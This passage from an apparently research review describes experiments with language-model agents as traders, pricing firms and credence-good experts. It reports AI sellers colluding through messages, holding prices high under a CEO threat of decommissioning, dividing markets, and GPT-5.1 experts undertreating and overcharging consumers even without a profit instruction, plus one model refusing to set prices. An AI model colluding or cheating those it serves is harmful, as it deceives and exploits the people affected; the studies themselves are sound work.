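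Struski and colleagues compared the reasoning Gemini agents wrote before a small improvement with what they wrote before crossing. Words such as "waiting", "secure" and "guarantee" were more common before crossing, and words such as "maximize" and "position" were rarer. The researchers sorted the most distinctive words into four groups (urgency, execution, strategy and optimisation), none of which is about the other trader's gain. This suggests that Gemini agents crossed to be sure of a trade, but the evidence is weak because the comparison would miss any word that was equally common before both kinds of move.

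### Offers that look like gifts

GPT-5.4 responded to the first offer of a run in a way that looks extremely generous. If a seller made that offer, the first buyer to respond almost always bid its entire reservation value, and sellers likewise asked for only their reservation value when a buyer had gone first. A buyer who values the good at $2.50 and bids $2.50 gains nothing if a seller accepts. A buyer who did this knowingly, when a lower bid would also have led to a trade, would need a w of at least one.

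But agents running on the same model then haggled over single cents for the rest of the round. Such a strong concern for others would be unlikely to disappear after one offer. Struski and colleagues think that the first price on the board acted as an anchor, pulling later offers towards it, even though the other side was free to open with a more ambitious offer. GPT-5.4 mini partly reversed the pattern. In some of its runs, the side that moved first opened at its reservation value, and the other side tried for a profit. These results look more like confusion about how to open a negotiation than a wish to benefit anyone.

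The difference between buyers and sellers also makes it hard to credit a model with a character. Supply and demand in this market are symmetric, and the buyers' and sellers' prompts differ only in the words that their roles require. Yet more than 90% of the GPT-5.4 mini sellers' reductions to the best ask were one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' increases to the best bid were larger than 25 cents. The sellers submitted about three times as many offers as the buyers, who often declined to post anything and then made a large move that was more likely to produce a trade. Average prices stayed above $2.00 in all five rounds, so the sellers gained more from the trades than the buyers did.

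Different learned habits for buying and selling are a likelier explanation for the buyers' large steps than concern for sellers. GPT-5.4 mini may have learned these habits from text in which sellers defend a price and buyers decide whether to pay it. Concern for sellers would explain the steps only if the model cared about the other side when buying but not when selling.

### Why the smallest model made the best market

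GPT-5.4 mini's buyers were also a major reason for its market's success, because their large bid increases closed the gap between bids and asks while there was still time to trade. Struski and colleagues were surprised that the least capable model produced the most efficient market. They caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size, but cite another study in which larger models also traded less like people.

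This is less surprising given the random traders described earlier, since a market can work well without clever traders. Market rules can get efficient results out of naive traders, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this argument assumes the traders' errors are independent, and agents running on the same model may share theirs. Among random traders, someone soon makes an offer that another can accept, but if 22 copies of GPT-5.4 all wait for the other side to give way, no one makes such an offer.

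### When agents can see the other side's values

Unlike the 22 traders, some of the agents in *Who Should Know What?* were shown what the other side stood to gain. In each auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed, final price. The program pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Ten recent models each traded in 30 such markets under several levels of information. At one level, an agent was given its own value and the rankings of the buyers and the sellers. At another, it was given everyone's exact values and costs.

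The agents traded well when they had only rankings. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 realised 97.4%. With exact figures, these shares fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. All of the ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with exact figures, though the loss was small for some (Claude Sonnet 5 went from 93.6% to 92.0%). The right buyers and sellers still met, but their bids and asks overlapped less often. Sellers in every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers in nine of the ten models offered further below their values.

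Raising an ask can be fair. A seller with a cost of $10 who learns that the buyer values the good at $90 might raise its ask from $20 to $50 because $50 splits the surplus evenly. But if the buyer had also bid $50, they would have traded. Whenever a profitable pair failed to trade, the bid was below the ask, so at least one of the two must have named a price that would have given it more than half of the pair's surplus. These failures were most common among pairs with the largest surplus.

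In a further test with four of the models, only one side received the exact figures. The sellers' share of the gains rose when only they had the figures and fell when only the buyers did. The agents used information about their counterparties mainly to get more from them. They were told to maximise their own expected payoff, so this behaviour is consistent with either obedience or indifference to the other side.

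People do not necessarily behave more considerately than language models. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports experiments in which human traders knew everyone's values and costs, and the competitive price gave them extremely unequal earnings. Prices still converged to that level, so full information neither moved them towards an equal split nor stopped the market from working. The rules may explain part of the contrast, since prices can only converge when traders have time to adjust them, and the language models had one attempt.

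### Sellers who can send each other messages

In the metal market that Agrawal and colleagues ran, sellers could work together against buyers. Each lot cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to buyers, and trades took place at the midpoint between the bid and the ask. Five buyers and five sellers could each trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The agents kept a memory of past rounds and a page of notes on strategy. The program opened each session with random bids between $80 and $85 and random asks between $95 and $100 so that all sessions started similarly.

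In the basic version, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, and all the agents were copies of GPT-4.1. Agrawal and colleagues then removed the messages, changed the sellers' model, or added a message from the company's chief executive. The chief executive told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and that, without healthy margins, "you will be decommissioned". The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have moved each figure.

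| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| GPT-4.1 without messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| GPT-4.1 with messages and the CEO's threat | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| All GPT-4.1, mixed buyers | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 (474–746) |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 (452–812) |
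| All Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 (463–613) |

Any price between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100 is a competitive equilibrium, because five buyers each want one lot and five sellers each offer one. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, but $96 is also an equilibrium price. At $96, sellers took about 80% of the surplus from each trade, which is the more useful fact for judging how they treated buyers.

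Messages raised the average trade price by $2.81, though the two intervals overlap. Seller behavior changed more clearly. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each seller's reasoning and scored it from 1 to 4 for signs of coordination, and the scores were significantly higher when sellers could send messages. The scorer gave nearly the same marks when asked repeatedly, but this consistency doesn't show that the marks were accurate. With messages, sellers also kept their asks above $90 on average, and the asks became more similar over the session.

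Sellers who coordinated more often ended up earning less, because they sold less. If every possible trade had taken place at $90, the sellers would have made $1,500 in total, and no group came near that. Dividing total profit by profit per trade gives about 43 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. By the same arithmetic, the buyers gained about $410 with messages and $980 without. Only about a fifth of that difference comes from higher prices on completed trades, and the rest comes from trades that didn't take place. These are rough estimates, because the profit figure without messages is very uncertain.

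The CEO's threat had a much larger and more certain effect on price, raising the average to $96.26. By the same arithmetic, only about 23 trades took place. In the tenth hour of one session, when nobody had traded, a seller was still asking $96.77 and wrote to the others that seller unity was their strongest tool. Holding out was a poor way to make money but a sensible response to the threat, which concerned the average price of closed trades and not their number. The buyers were worse off because the CEO had told the sellers to care about margins.

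The average price instead fell to $86.24 (85.15–87.30) when sellers learned that a regulator was monitoring their messages and could revoke their licences for collusion. When the CEO's threat was also present, it was $96.16 (95.65–96.55), almost the same as with the threat alone. Sellers who faced only the regulator charged buyers less than any other group, apparently because they had been warned, so low prices in this market can easily arise without any concern for the buyer.

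### Compromise, caution or weak bargaining?

Agrawal and colleagues describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers as more willing to compromise with buyers than GPT-4.1 sellers. The Claude sellers traded at an average of $88.63 and the GPT-4.1 sellers at $91.44. The intervals overlap, so part or all of the gap could be chance. If the gap is real, it has at least three possible explanations.

Each Claude seller's prompt stated its own cost but not the buyers' $100 valuation, so a seller at $88.63 could not have known whether it was taking a small share of the surplus or nearly all of it. This makes it harder to interpret "compromise" as giving something up for the buyers' sake. People also compromise for selfish reasons, when a smaller gain is better than no deal.

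Agrawal and colleagues write that Claude sellers lowered their asks to secure trades, which is consistent with caution. By a rough count, the Claude sellers made about 62 trades and the GPT-4.1 sellers about 53, as one would expect if the Claude sellers were more cautious.

The case that Claude sellers bargained weakly is that their extra trades did not make up for their lower price. They earned $536, while GPT-4.1 sellers earned $603. But the intervals for these profits also overlap, and profits differed more with the mix of buyers than with the sellers' model. GPT-4.1 sellers with messages earned $451 when all the buyers were GPT-4.1, and $603 when the buyers were a mixture of GPT-4.1 and Claude.

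On the same figures, the Claude sellers earned about $66 less than the GPT-4.1 sellers, while the buyers facing them gained roughly $255 more. A seller who knew this in advance and valued the buyers' gains about a quarter as much as its own would have been indifferent between the two ways of selling, so fairly mild concern for buyers could account for the Claude sellers' behaviour. However, the errors are so large that the true sacrifice could easily be zero, in which case no concern would be needed to explain it.

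The individual asks would be more informative than the averages, because sellers could see the bids. A cautious seller who sees a bid of $94 has no reason to ask for $80, since a higher ask would also secure the trade. If Claude sellers often asked for much less than a visible bid, generosity or weak bargaining would be a better explanation than caution. If they lowered their asks only until a buyer's bid met them, caution would be enough to explain their behavior.

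### Are high prices a sign of collusion?

Agrawal and colleagues count both coordination among sellers, open or unspoken, and prices above the competitive level as signs of collusion. They suggest that a seller who cuts its ask by one cent while the market is stuck may be signalling to the other sellers that it wants to cooperate.

Struski and colleagues object that both high prices and one-cent cuts appear when nobody is colluding. Language models often don't reach the competitive price even when they trade honestly, which undermines the usual assumption that a higher price needs a special explanation. In Struski and colleagues' own markets, sellers couldn't send messages, yet GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above $2.00 in every round and Gemini's in four rounds of five. One-cent steps were the normal way to trade, for buyers as well as sellers in most of the markets. An agent that copies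 the prices on the board can look just like one keeping to a secret agreement.

The objection is strong against claims that rest on a price level alone, but much weaker against comparisons. The sellers under the CEO's threat used the same model in the same market as the sellers without it, so a general failure to reach equilibrium cannot explain a difference of almost $6. It also cannot explain messages in which sellers openly urge each other not to undercut. And such a failure is no reason to expect high prices rather than low ones, since GPT-5.4's average price was below $2.00 in three of five rounds.

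Human sellers can also keep prices high without communicating. In another of Smith's sessions, every seller had the same cost of $3.10, and competition should have driven the price down to that. Instead, it stayed at about $3.30, even after demand fell. Smith wrote that the sellers presented a "solid front". He then ran the market again with real money, paying traders their profits plus five cents for each completed trade, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. The students had apparently seen no point in selling at zero profit until they were paid for each trade. A price that looks like collusion may therefore result from how the experiment rewards a marginal sale.

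In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran Agrawal and colleagues' market with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, and gave the sellers both the messages and the CEO's threat. Only one of five sessions ended up trading above $92, at $97.13, and the other four traded between $86.68 and $90.50. The threat's strong effect on GPT-4.1 may therefore not carry over to later models, although five sessions are too few to be sure.

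In each of these sessions, all five sellers asked the same price every hour. Cahyono then continued each session in several ways, including withdrawing the threat and erasing the sellers' memories and messages, but the price never changed. Sellers with no memory of the earlier hours matched the price in the public record of trades, so they could not have been keeping an agreement. Cahyono points out that each seller has only one lot to sell per hour and there are as many buyers as sellers, so a seller gains nothing by undercutting the rest. This market has no mechanism for correcting a high or low price.

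### Solar power at a rising price

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten households with solar panels selling electricity to ten neighbours without them for 100 rounds. GPT-5 mini set every bid and ask. Sellers did steadily better at the buyers' expense, with no messages between them. The grid would buy power from any seller at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sell it to any buyer at 20, so each kilowatt-hour traded between neighbours produced 10 cents of surplus. All trades in a round took place at a single price, halfway between the last matched bid and the last matched ask.

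The price started at about 14 cents, which gave sellers 40% of the surplus. It kept rising until the simulation ended, when it had reached about 18 cents and gave them 80%. The amount of power traded stayed high, so the buyers' losses came entirely from the price.

Lotfi and colleagues explain the rise by the buyers' lack of a good alternative. A buyer would rather pay a neighbour 18 cents than pay the grid 20, so buyers kept accepting, and sellers learned from each sale that they could ask for a little more. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same argument applies to sellers. A seller would rather take 12 cents from a neighbour than 10 from the grid, so buyers could have pushed the price down. The two sides also had equal numbers of traders and equal amounts of electricity. For some reason, GPT-5 mini was more persistent as a seller than as a buyer, and GPT-5.4 mini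 showed a similar difference in Struski and colleagues' market.

Some of the price rise can happen without any reasoning about buyers. Lotfi and colleagues also ran the market with a simple learning program that mostly repeats whichever price has paid best so far and sometimes tries another at random. Its price settled at about 16.5 cents, also above the halfway point of 15. The language models' prices rose further and had not stopped rising.

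Unlike the metal sellers, these sellers could work out how the price affected buyers, because the prompt gave them both grid prices. At 18 cents, for example, a buyer saves 2 cents and a seller gains 8. They raised their asks anyway, under an instruction to maximise their own surplus. Ignorance of the buyers' position therefore can't explain the higher asks, but the sellers may still have cared a good deal about buyers, since even a seller with a w of 0.5 would have wanted a higher price. A seller who wanted to keep the price at 15 cents could seldom have done so alone, because the price depended on the last matched bid and ask, and the last matched ask usually belonged to another seller.

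## Do sellers that post prices hold back from overcharging buyers?

Sellers mostly do not hold back. Language models that post prices tend to charge more than the competitive price, and buyers lose more than sellers gain. Posted-price markets test concern for buyers better than the double auctions do, because a seller that sets its own price can always help its customers by lowering it. But the buyers in these experiments are usually a formula, and the prompts tell the sellers to pursue profit, so high prices are weaker evidence about the models' regard for buyers than one might expect.

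### Two sellers and a temptation

In the market that Fish and colleagues used, two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost $1 each to make. Both name a price at the same time, period after period. A formula then works out how many of about 100 potential customers buy from each seller:

q₁ = 100 · A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25)

Here q₁ is the first seller's sales, p₁ is its price, and A₁ measures how attractive its offer is. A₂ measures the same for the rival's offer, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. A seller that raises its price loses only some of its customers because the products differ.

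If each seller maximized only its current-period profit, both would charge $1.47, where neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. Economists call this the Bertrand–Nash price, and these experiments treat it as the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92. The table adds buyers' surplus, calculated with the standard formula for this kind of demand.

| Both sellers charge | Each seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
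|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | $22.29 | $71.50 |
| $1.70 | $30.42 | $50.80 |
| $1.92 (monopoly) | $33.75 | $32.70 |
| $2.20 | $28.40 | $16.00 |

Going from the competitive price to the monopoly price costs buyers $38.80 per period and earns the two sellers a combined $22.90. The remaining $15.90 is lost because some customers who valued the product at more than $1 stop buying it. Raising the price above $1.92 hurts the sellers as well as the buyers.

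When both sellers charge the monopoly price of $1.92, each earns $33.75 per period but is tempted to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to $1.66, its profit rises to about $41.20 and its rival's falls to about $20. But the rival can respond by dropping to $1.47 for good. The seller that cut first then earns $22.29 per period, so a single period of retaliation wipes out its gain. Two patient and entirely selfish sellers can therefore keep prices high without ever agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion.

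Concern for buyers would be visible here. When both sellers charge $1.47, one that cuts its price to $1.45 loses about 5 cents and makes buyers about $1.10 better off, so a seller with a w of just 0.05 would make the cut. If both sellers gave half weight to the buyers' surplus and thought only about the current period, the price would settle near $1.24. (The cut to $1.45 also costs the rival almost a dollar, so a seller that cared equally about its rival would have much less reason to make it.)

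### A sentence about undercutting

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no rival. They used two prompts, P1 and P2, which both instructed the model to maximise long-run profit. P1 added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

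The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 periods and averaged the results from the last 50 periods. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts. P2 sellers charged $1.69 on average and earned $28.62 per period. P1 sellers charged significantly more, in some runs more than $1.92, and their profits were close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and all 20 answers under each prompt were yes. The sentence in P2 therefore gave the agents no new information, and seems to have worked by drawing their attention to the effect of undercutting on sales.

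The effect also appears in a newer model. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 sellers with the P1 prompt charged $1.79 on average, well above $1.47.

### Rewinding the market

P1 sellers also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this worry affected their prices, Fish and colleagues returned each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and asked it for a price again. This method is impossible with human subjects. Over 3,024 trials, the agents set prices about 4 cents higher than they had originally.

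Although erasing the notes could have changed prices by itself, the inserted sentences must have mattered, because prices fell by about 4 cents when the researchers erased the notes and inserted a sentence about undercutting. The price-war sentence had a larger effect on P2 sellers (6 cents) than on P1 sellers (2 cents), as expected if P1 sellers were already cautious. But 4 cents is a small part of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so Fish and colleagues describe fear of price wars as a contributing cause.

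The fear of a price war may have been exaggerated. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a P1 seller lowered its own by about 1 cent on average in the next period, and a P2 seller by much less. These averages could hide a few sharp reactions, but they don't look like a price war. When a P1 seller faced a P2 seller, the P1 seller charged more and earned less, so its high prices hurt its customers and didn't especially benefit its principal.

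### Dividing the customers

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* and later extended the work to six models. Two firms choose how much of each of two products to make, and each firm can make one product for $40 and the other for $50. The price of a product starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for each unit the firms produce.

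If both firms compete in both products, theory predicts a price of $63.33. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less to make and chooses the most profitable quantity, the price is $70. Compared with competition, the firms then gain about $356 per round on each product, and buyers lose about $444. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up alone in one product, and buyers received 73% of the surplus that competition would have given them. Neither firm returned to the product it had left, although at the $70 price it could have earned about $200 per round by doing so until its rival reacted.

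Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents understood the threat of retaliation. Some of the agents' notes support this interpretation, including one in which a GPT-4.1 firm planned to watch for "sudden retaliation". But the prompt had already suggested that producing very little or none of a product might be justified if that was more profitable. Specialising in the product that is cheaper to make also saves money, and it harms buyers only if the firms also restrict output. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

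### Which interventions lowered prices

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three ways to lower prices. The first was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties.

The second intervention was a penalty that Garra did not tell the agents about, so they saw only their reduced profit. The program tracked how far and for how long prices had been above $1.47, estimated the chance that a regulator would notice, and deducted the expected damages from each seller's profit. The third added another seller, which picked a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 each period.

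| Condition | Average price with P1 | Average price with P2 | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.39 |

Each cell had only seven runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The result with the hidden penalty is the most useful for interpreting the agents' behaviour. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. P1 prices still fell almost to the competitive level, apparently because high prices were no longer profitable.

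Without any intervention, P2 sellers charged $1.40, which is below the competitive price. A more natural explanation than concern for buyers is that they overdid the undercutting mentioned in their prompt. Two sellers who gave buyers a weight of about 0.17 would also have charged $1.40, but the same model charged $1.73 under P1, and neither prompt mentions the buyers' welfare.

Written rules against collusion have had mixed results. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied a market like Lin and colleagues' and compared a prompt-based ban on collusion with outside enforcement. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), enforcement reduced collusion but the ban did not. Yet in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini did respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Even when a warning works, it may work because the seller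 expects a penalty, as with the regulator in Agrawal and colleagues' metal market.

### A formula is not a counterparty

People sometimes turn down unfair offers, which gives even a selfish seller a reason for restraint. Replacing buyers with a formula removes that reason, along with the person a seller might care about. The agents in Fish and colleagues' market did not know the formula and never saw the buyers' surplus.

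The prompt describes a user selling a product to customers, so a model may well treat the customers as real. Its prices would then be some evidence of how it treats people it has only read about. But a model that suspects the market is simulated would have no reason to charge less, even if it cared a great deal about people.

A high price has at least three possible explanations. The seller may be indifferent to buyers, pursuing the goal in its prompt, or cautious about its rival. These can all be true at once, but they predict different results when the experiment changes.

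Caution explains why a seller doesn't undercut, and the rewound runs are good evidence of this. Lee's markets, which had four sellers and used the cheapest models from four companies, provide some further evidence. When Gemini sellers shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek sellers, Gemini raised its price first, the others followed but charged a few cents less, and Gemini earned less than they did. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A seller trying to get as much as possible from its customers would have defended its sales better.

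But caution about rivals cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also charged high prices when it had no rivals. In Fish and colleagues' test with a single seller, it earned at least 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of the later periods. Caution also hurts buyers, and the seller must be willing to accept that. In the two-seller example, a lasting price war costs each seller $11.46 per period and gives buyers $38.80, so a seller that knew these figures and avoided the war would have to give buyers a weight below about 0.3.

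Keppo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that sellers were pursuing their assigned goal. They told some DeepSeek-R1 agents to maximise long-term profit and others to consider only the short term. Two long-term sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, a mixed pair charged 10% more, and two short-term sellers charged about the competitive price. A high price harms buyers equally in every case, so that harm cannot explain the difference.

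Sellers do not follow every such instruction closely. Fish and colleagues added to P2 that profit now is better than profit later, but the average price stayed at $1.69. The agents even wrote about price wars more often. Perhaps the instruction was too mild, since the goal was still profit over many periods.

The short-sighted sellers are also the best evidence for indifference. They had little reason to fear retaliation, and a seller that gave much weight to buyers' interests would have charged less than the competitive price. The plans in Fish and colleagues' experiment also suggest indifference. A program sorted the 88,419 sentences by meaning into 20 groups, on topics such as profitable price ranges, competitors and sales trends. None of the groups is about whether customers are getting a fair deal. Customers appear in the plans mainly as sales volume or as a limit on what the seller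 can charge. One sampled sentence is advice to avoid radical price changes so as to keep customers' trust, but a profit-seeking shop would also want to keep that trust.

The prompt asks for plans that maximise profit, which weakens this evidence. An agent that cares somewhat about buyers might still leave that concern out of its plan and prices because it thinks the decision belongs to the user. None of these experiments tested sellers in the same market without a profit goal, so they cannot show whether the sellers were indifferent to buyers or were following instructions.

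A small amount of restraint could also go unnoticed in the published figures. In the market with a single seller, the most profitable price is about $1.80. A seller that gave buyers a weight of 0.2 would charge about $1.75, which would make buyers almost $4 better off and cost the seller 40 cents. It would still earn more than 99% of the maximum profit, and would pass Fish and colleagues' test for finding the monopoly price.

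Some high prices are mistakes. In Lee's markets with four copies of GPT-5 nano, prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Customers paid more, but the sellers captured none of the extra profit that a monopoly could have earned. A researcher who looked only at prices might mistake these sellers, who were the least competent, for the greediest.

The most direct sign of concern for buyers came from Claude 2.1, which stopped setting prices within the first six periods in two of its three runs as a single seller. In one refusal, it said that its advice might "take advantage of consumers". This may have been a trained reaction to a request that sounded improper, and the model set prices throughout the third run. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much later model, did not refuse in Lee's experiment. Groups of four Haiku sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, the largest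 share of any model Lee tested.

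## What do sellers do when they know more than the buyer?

Language-model sellers that know more than the buyer often cheat. In one experiment, they did so even when nobody had told them to pursue profit. In the double auctions and pricing games, buyers knew what they were getting, so a seller could treat them badly only through the price. Many real sellers can also misdescribe a product or do a job badly, and the buyer may not find out until after paying, if ever.

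When a buyer can check quality before paying, a seller gains nothing by lying, so a truthful description is weak evidence that the seller cares about the buyer. It is stronger evidence when the buyer cannot check, because the seller could have earned more by lying. The seller may also choose how to behave after the price is settled, and Schmidt's theory of incomplete contracts predicts that concern for the buyer will still show in that choice. Even a small weight w on the buyer's payoff can be enough to keep such a seller honest.

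### Experts, consumers and hidden problems

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built a market for a credence good, using GPT-5.1 for every trader. Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving the problem is worth $10 to the consumer. Each expert has one treatment that costs $6 to provide and solves both kinds of problem, and another that costs $2 and solves only small problems.

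Each expert first posts a price for each treatment. A consumer can visit one expert or stay away and receive $1.60. The expert learns which problem a visitor has, chooses a treatment and charges one of the two posted prices. The visitor has to pay even if the problem remains.

An expert can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, and overtreatment means giving the expensive one for a small problem. Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment but charging for the expensive one.

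Erlei and Meub ran the market under three sets of rules. With no institution, experts can undertreat, overtreat or overcharge consumers. With verifiability, consumers can see which treatment they received, so the expert must charge the matching price. With liability, the expert must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment.

They also varied the objective in the experts' prompt. They told the expert to maximise its own payoff, told it "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", told it to maximise the two players' total payoff, or left the objective blank, which was the default. They ran 50 one-shot markets for each of the 12 combinations, or 600 in all.

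Economic theory predicts that, without an institution, selfish experts will always provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. A consumer who expects this would pay the higher price every time and gain $10 half the time, so a visit is worth $5 minus that price on average. With prices in whole dollars, visiting is better than staying away only if the price is $3 or less. With verifiability, experts can make honesty believable by charging $3 and $7, because they then earn $1 from either treatment and have no reason to choose the wrong one.

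GPT-5.1 priced quite differently. The table shows the average prices of the cheap and costly treatments, rounded to the dollar, and the number of consumers who came.

| Objective prompt | No institution | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | $5 and $8, none came | $4 and $7, all came | $8 and $8, all came |
| Own payoff | $5 and $7, none came | $5 and $9, none came | $8 and $8, all came |
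| Fairness | $4 and $8, none came | $6 and $8, none came | $6 and $8, all came |
| Total payoff | $2 and $6, nearly all came | $2 and $3, all came | $2 and $6, all came |

With no institution, the default experts and those pursuing their own payoff always intended to provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Experts pursuing total payoff or fairness almost never intended to cheat, apart from some overtreatment by the fairness experts. Consumers could see only the prices, so they avoided the fairness experts as well as the default and self-interested ones. The total-payoff experts attracted consumers by charging so little that they lost money.

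### The cost of honesty

At the prices the default expert set with no institution, $5 and $8, honesty would have cost it $4 for each consumer with a big problem. If it provides the costly treatment for $8, it earns $2, and the consumer, who gets $10 of value, also gains $2. If it provides the cheap treatment and still charges $8, it earns $6 and the consumer loses $8.

Cheating therefore gains the expert $4 and costs the consumer $10. The expert should be honest if

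2 + 2w ≥ 6 − 8w

which means w ≥ 0.4. The prices do not affect this threshold as long as the expert charges the same amount for either treatment, because cheating always saves it $4 in costs and always destroys $10 of value.

Small problems are a weaker test. Honest treatment at $5 earns the expert $3 and gives the consumer $5. Overcharging at $8 earns the expert $6 and leaves the consumer $2, so it moves $3 from the consumer to the expert. To give up that $3, an expert would have to value the consumer's dollar as highly as its own. An expert with a w of 0.5 would properly treat every big problem and overcharge for every small one.

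Overtreatment is odd because it costs the consumer money without earning the expert more. At the fairness experts' prices of $4 and $8, honest treatment of a small problem gives the expert $2 and the consumer $6, while overtreatment gives them $2 each. Only an expert who minds earning less than the consumer would prefer to overtreat. The fairness experts' overtreatment is therefore consistent with inequity aversion, though it hurts the consumer.

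### Cheating consumers who never came

In the one-shot markets with no institution, no consumer visited a default expert, so all of that cheating was intended but never carried out. Erlei and Meub had each expert decide how it would treat all four consumers before any consumer chose whom to visit. These decisions are still evidence, because the experts did not know that nobody would come, and their choices would have applied to anyone who did. But the decisions harmed no one, and they may have been easier to make than decisions about a customer who was already waiting.

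Under verifiability, every consumer came to the default experts and the experts still cheated widely, which removes this doubt. At average prices of $4 and $7, treating a big problem honestly earns the expert $1 and the consumer $3. Undertreatment earns the expert $2 and costs the consumer $4. Compared with honest treatment, the expert gains $1 and the consumer is $7 worse off, so a w of about 0.14 would be enough for honesty. The cheating under verifiability is therefore much stronger evidence against concern for the consumer than the experts' intentions with no institution.

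Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions correctly, and it chose the right treatments when the objective prompt mentioned fairness or total payoff. The default experts were also not following an instruction to make money. Such an instruction was the main difficulty in interpreting the pricing experiments.

But the experts' prompt was not entirely neutral. It told them to pretend to be a participant, find a strategy to play the game and plan ahead. It also reminded them that there would be no future visits and that they had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem. These sentences describe a game to be won, so a model could easily have adopted winning as its goal even though the prompt didn't state one. The experts also knew that the other seven players were AI agents, whom the instructions called only "Player A" and "Player B". Their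 cheating shows little regard for an anonymous AI player in a game, but it is weaker evidence about how GPT-5.1 would treat a sick or worried person.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports earlier one-shot experiments with human consumers. Language-model experts earned substantially more than human experts, at the consumers' expense. In one condition, Erlei gave the model data from earlier markets between people and let consumers verify treatments. The model then set sensible prices and attracted more consumers, but undertreated them on a large scale, even though they were real people with money at stake.

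Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. The two most popular choices by far were the expert's own payoff and the total payoff. When consumers could see which objective an expert had chosen, they favoured experts who had told their models to consider consumers. The choices of objective are evidence about the experts, who may have been generous or may have wanted more customers.

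### Sixteen rounds, and the human comparison

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition. Prices fell quickly, and with self-interested experts almost all consumers took part from the fourth round on, but cheating continued. Consumers paid attention to price and largely ignored which treatment was more profitable for the expert, so an expert could cheat and still attract them with low prices.

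The design copies an experiment with 936 human participants in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), so the agents' results can be compared with people's. The table shows the markets that had no institution and where consumers could not recognise an expert from one round to the next. Incomes are averages per person or agent per round.

| Experts | Consumers who came | Price paid | Big problems undertreated | Overcharging | Consumer's income | Expert's income |
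|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | $5.35 | 73% | 79% | $1.21 | $2.36 |
| Default | 77% | $4.66 | nearly 100% | 62% | $1.61 | $2.04 |
| Own payoff | 67% | $3.95 | 100% | 99% | $2.50 | $1.31 |
| Fairness | 100% | $4.37 | 2% | 4% | $5.55 | −$0.01 |
| Total payoff | 100% | $3.43 | 6% | 7% | $6.23 | −$0.82 |

Human experts also cheated often, undertreating almost three-quarters of big problems. But their behavior varied between experts or from one occasion to the next, while GPT-5.1 cheated on big problems almost always or almost never, depending on the prompt. The model's consumers also mostly chose the cheapest expert. In the default markets, an expert with any customers had about three of the four consumers, compared with 1.5 in the human markets.

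In these later rounds, an honest expert would often have had to sell at a loss. The default experts' customers faced an average price of about $5.15 for the costly treatment, which costs $6 to provide. An expert with some concern for consumers might still refuse to lose money on them, but it had set the price itself and could have charged enough to cover the costly treatment.

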